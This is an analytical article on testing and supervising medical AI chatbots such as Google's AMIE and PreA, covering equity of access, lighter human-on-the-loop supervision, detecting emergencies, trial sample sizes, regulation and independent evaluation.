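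Basu's concern about fairness extends beyond the choice of device. Even a helpful tool can widen health gaps if some people find it much harder to use than others. Allowing phones would let more people take part, but it wouldn't help those who struggle to read and write English. The Fitbit study also excludes them.

Google's researchers and outside experts largely agree on the value of voice and video. Dominic Oliver, a psychiatry researcher at Oxford, gave text-only conversation as one reason he thinks AMIE and MIRA are not ready, because doctors also learn from how patients speak and behave. Oliver has received consultancy fees from Google DeepMind for other work. Palepu and Schaekermann also note that typing can be hard for people with limited digital or health literacy, so speech could help some of the people whom phone access alone would leave out.

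Google has since built the video version, which occasionally made errors in perception and reasoning in automated tests. It also has technical faults that interrupt the conversation. Some of these come from Project Astra, the Google prototype it runs on. Palepu and Schaekermann want to test the video version with real patients and on conditions that actors can't portray, with stronger safeguards.

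Brodeur and colleagues suggest another use of sound. Some clinics have "ambient scribes", programs that listen to a visit and draft the doctor's notes. If the doctor says aloud that the woman's lungs are clear, a scribe could pass that to AMIE, which could then move pneumonia down its list of possible diagnoses. AMIE would be taking part in the visit itself, which the Boston results don't cover.

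### Fewer doctors watching

Brodeur and colleagues call live supervision the "gold standard" but acknowledge that it takes a lot of doctors' time. In a trial large enough to study harm, if each of 2,300 patients in the chatbot arm needed a doctor for half an hour, supervision would take 1,150 hours. They still want close human involvement in the next, larger trials, and expect these to show which cases need less. They call the lighter arrangement "human-on-the-loop", meaning that a person monitors the system and can step in but doesn't take part in each decision.

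In tests with actors, Google has already tried one lighter arrangement, in which AMIE gives no individual advice and a doctor reviews the case afterwards. Included Health uses another for its own assistant, sorting questions into standard, high-risk and emergency tiers and sending the riskier ones to clinicians. During the pilot, staff also read every clinical conversation each day. The company reports that this cut unnecessary handoffs to clinicians for standard-risk questions by 65% and kept safety high.

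The figure for handoffs is useful, but the company's announcement gives no count of errors. The assistant handles routine questions, which is easier than working out why someone is ill. Daily review can find a bad answer only after the patient has read it, so in an emergency the patient's safety depends on the sorting.

Basu asks for similar safeguards, including a way to flag uncertain answers and send those cases to a clinician. This may be hard with AMIE, whose confidence was not clearly lower in the Boston chats where its first diagnosis was wrong. Fixed rules, such as sending every patient with chest pain to a nurse, would be cruder but probably safer to start with.

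Omissions are also a problem. Live Well News reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six of the Boston chats. The researchers should have to show that any lighter system of supervision would have caught those chats. They could check this with little effort by giving the transcripts to new reviewers who don't know which chats needed a correction.

Tao and colleagues found no significant difference between patients who used PreA alone and those who had help from staff, and they take this as evidence that it can work by itself. Basu accepts that patients could manage without help, but not that this proves the chatbot safe on its own. The staff were there to help people use PreA, and a patient who can use it without help may still get a dangerous answer.

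### Emergencies

Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how AMIE handles real emergencies, and they ask for studies that don't screen patients first. The physicians who supervised the chats raised the same issue. Payne, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *AI in primary care*, warn that a chatbot released widely without careful design and oversight could reinforce the public's tendency to underestimate how serious a problem is.

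Midhun Parakkal Unni of the University of Sheffield, one of the Science Media Centre's experts, warned that simulations may not capture how people behave when their lives are at risk. A person with crushing chest pain may stop after typing three words, while an actor with a script would usually keep answering questions.

Measuring how often AMIE misses emergencies would take a large study, because emergencies are rare among people who contact a clinic. If they make up 2% of chats, a study of 1,000 chats would include about 20 emergencies. Even if AMIE recognized all 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To show that it misses fewer than one emergency in 20, the researchers would need 59 emergencies without a miss, or roughly 2,950 chats.

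The researchers would also have to count false alarms, because a chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency room would never miss an emergency but would be useless to a clinic and expensive for patients. The safest design would probably have AMIE question patients while triage staff assess the same people independently and act on their own judgment. The researchers could then count AMIE's misses without any patient depending on its answer.

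### Regulators and independent testing

Brodeur and colleagues write that they will work with regulators, among others, to validate their medical models and explore safe uses, but they don't name a regulator or describe an application. The ethics board's approval in Boston covered a research study, not routine use. PreA's developers, by contrast, intend to turn it into a regulated medical device and are discussing commercial licenses.

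Valencia expects any such system to go through the legally required testing with patients. He also considers it impossible to rely on a system without independent evaluation. MIRA's developers have made this possible by releasing their system, but Google has kept AMIE's code and instructions private, partly for safety.

Both concerns are reasonable, and a compromise seems possible. Without handing over the code, Google could let outside researchers test a fixed version of AMIE on Google's computers, using cases that Google has never seen. That would address Valencia's worry that a model may have been trained on the test cases. Finding out whether AMIE works in another hospital would still require a trial there.

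Any approval would also have to deal with updates. Basu argues that a trial's results apply to one version of a system at one time, because the same program could perform better or worse on a newer model. Oliver points out that the versions in the two *Nature* papers were about two years old by the time the papers appeared, and that newer ones may well be more capable. Requiring a new trial for every update would keep patients on outdated models, but ignoring updates would let untested versions into use. Repeating a fixed set of simulated cases after each change would catch obvious faults, and a new clinical study could follow when the model or its intended use changes substantially.

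### How much AMIE could do alone

Brodeur and colleagues foresee AI agents assessing patients and making decisions on their own "in certain clinical scenarios", which they don't specify. They say this would require, among other things, strong safeguards and further safety studies in real situations, and they accept that patients can't be expected to catch the system's mistakes.

Outside commentators are more cautious. Miranda Gómez expects AI to do administrative and analytical work while doctors keep the final decisions. Catherine Pope, a medical sociologist at Oxford, thinks these systems are unlikely to replace doctors and expects many people to argue that AI can't replace the human side of care. Basu supports using tools like PreA now to prepare referrals under a clinician's supervision, but not to diagnose patients independently. He fears that poorer patients could end up talking mostly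 to software while richer ones keep their time with doctors. He works for a company that serves low-income patients, so he knows this problem well but also has a stake in it.

Payne and colleagues think language models work well as "secretaries" that organize and summarize known information, but badly when they have to produce new medical interpretations where the stakes are high. By that standard, AMIE could interview the woman with the cough and send her doctor a summary, but shouldn't tell her that she might have pneumonia.

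The PreA trial gives some support for this narrower job. According to *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, 72 of the doctors found PreA useful or very useful, and 56 of them named history-taking among its most valuable features. But in the first test with actors, AMIE was better than doctors at diagnosis and only about as good at taking histories. Limiting AMIE to history-taking would reduce the risk of frightening or misleading patients, but might also lose the benefit of its stronger diagnoses.

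A trial could settle much of this disagreement by comparing three groups: usual care, an interview with a summary for the doctor, and an interview with possible diagnoses for both doctor and patient. To detect a difference between harm rates of 1% and 2% in any two groups, it would need about 6,900 patients in total, and more if the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.
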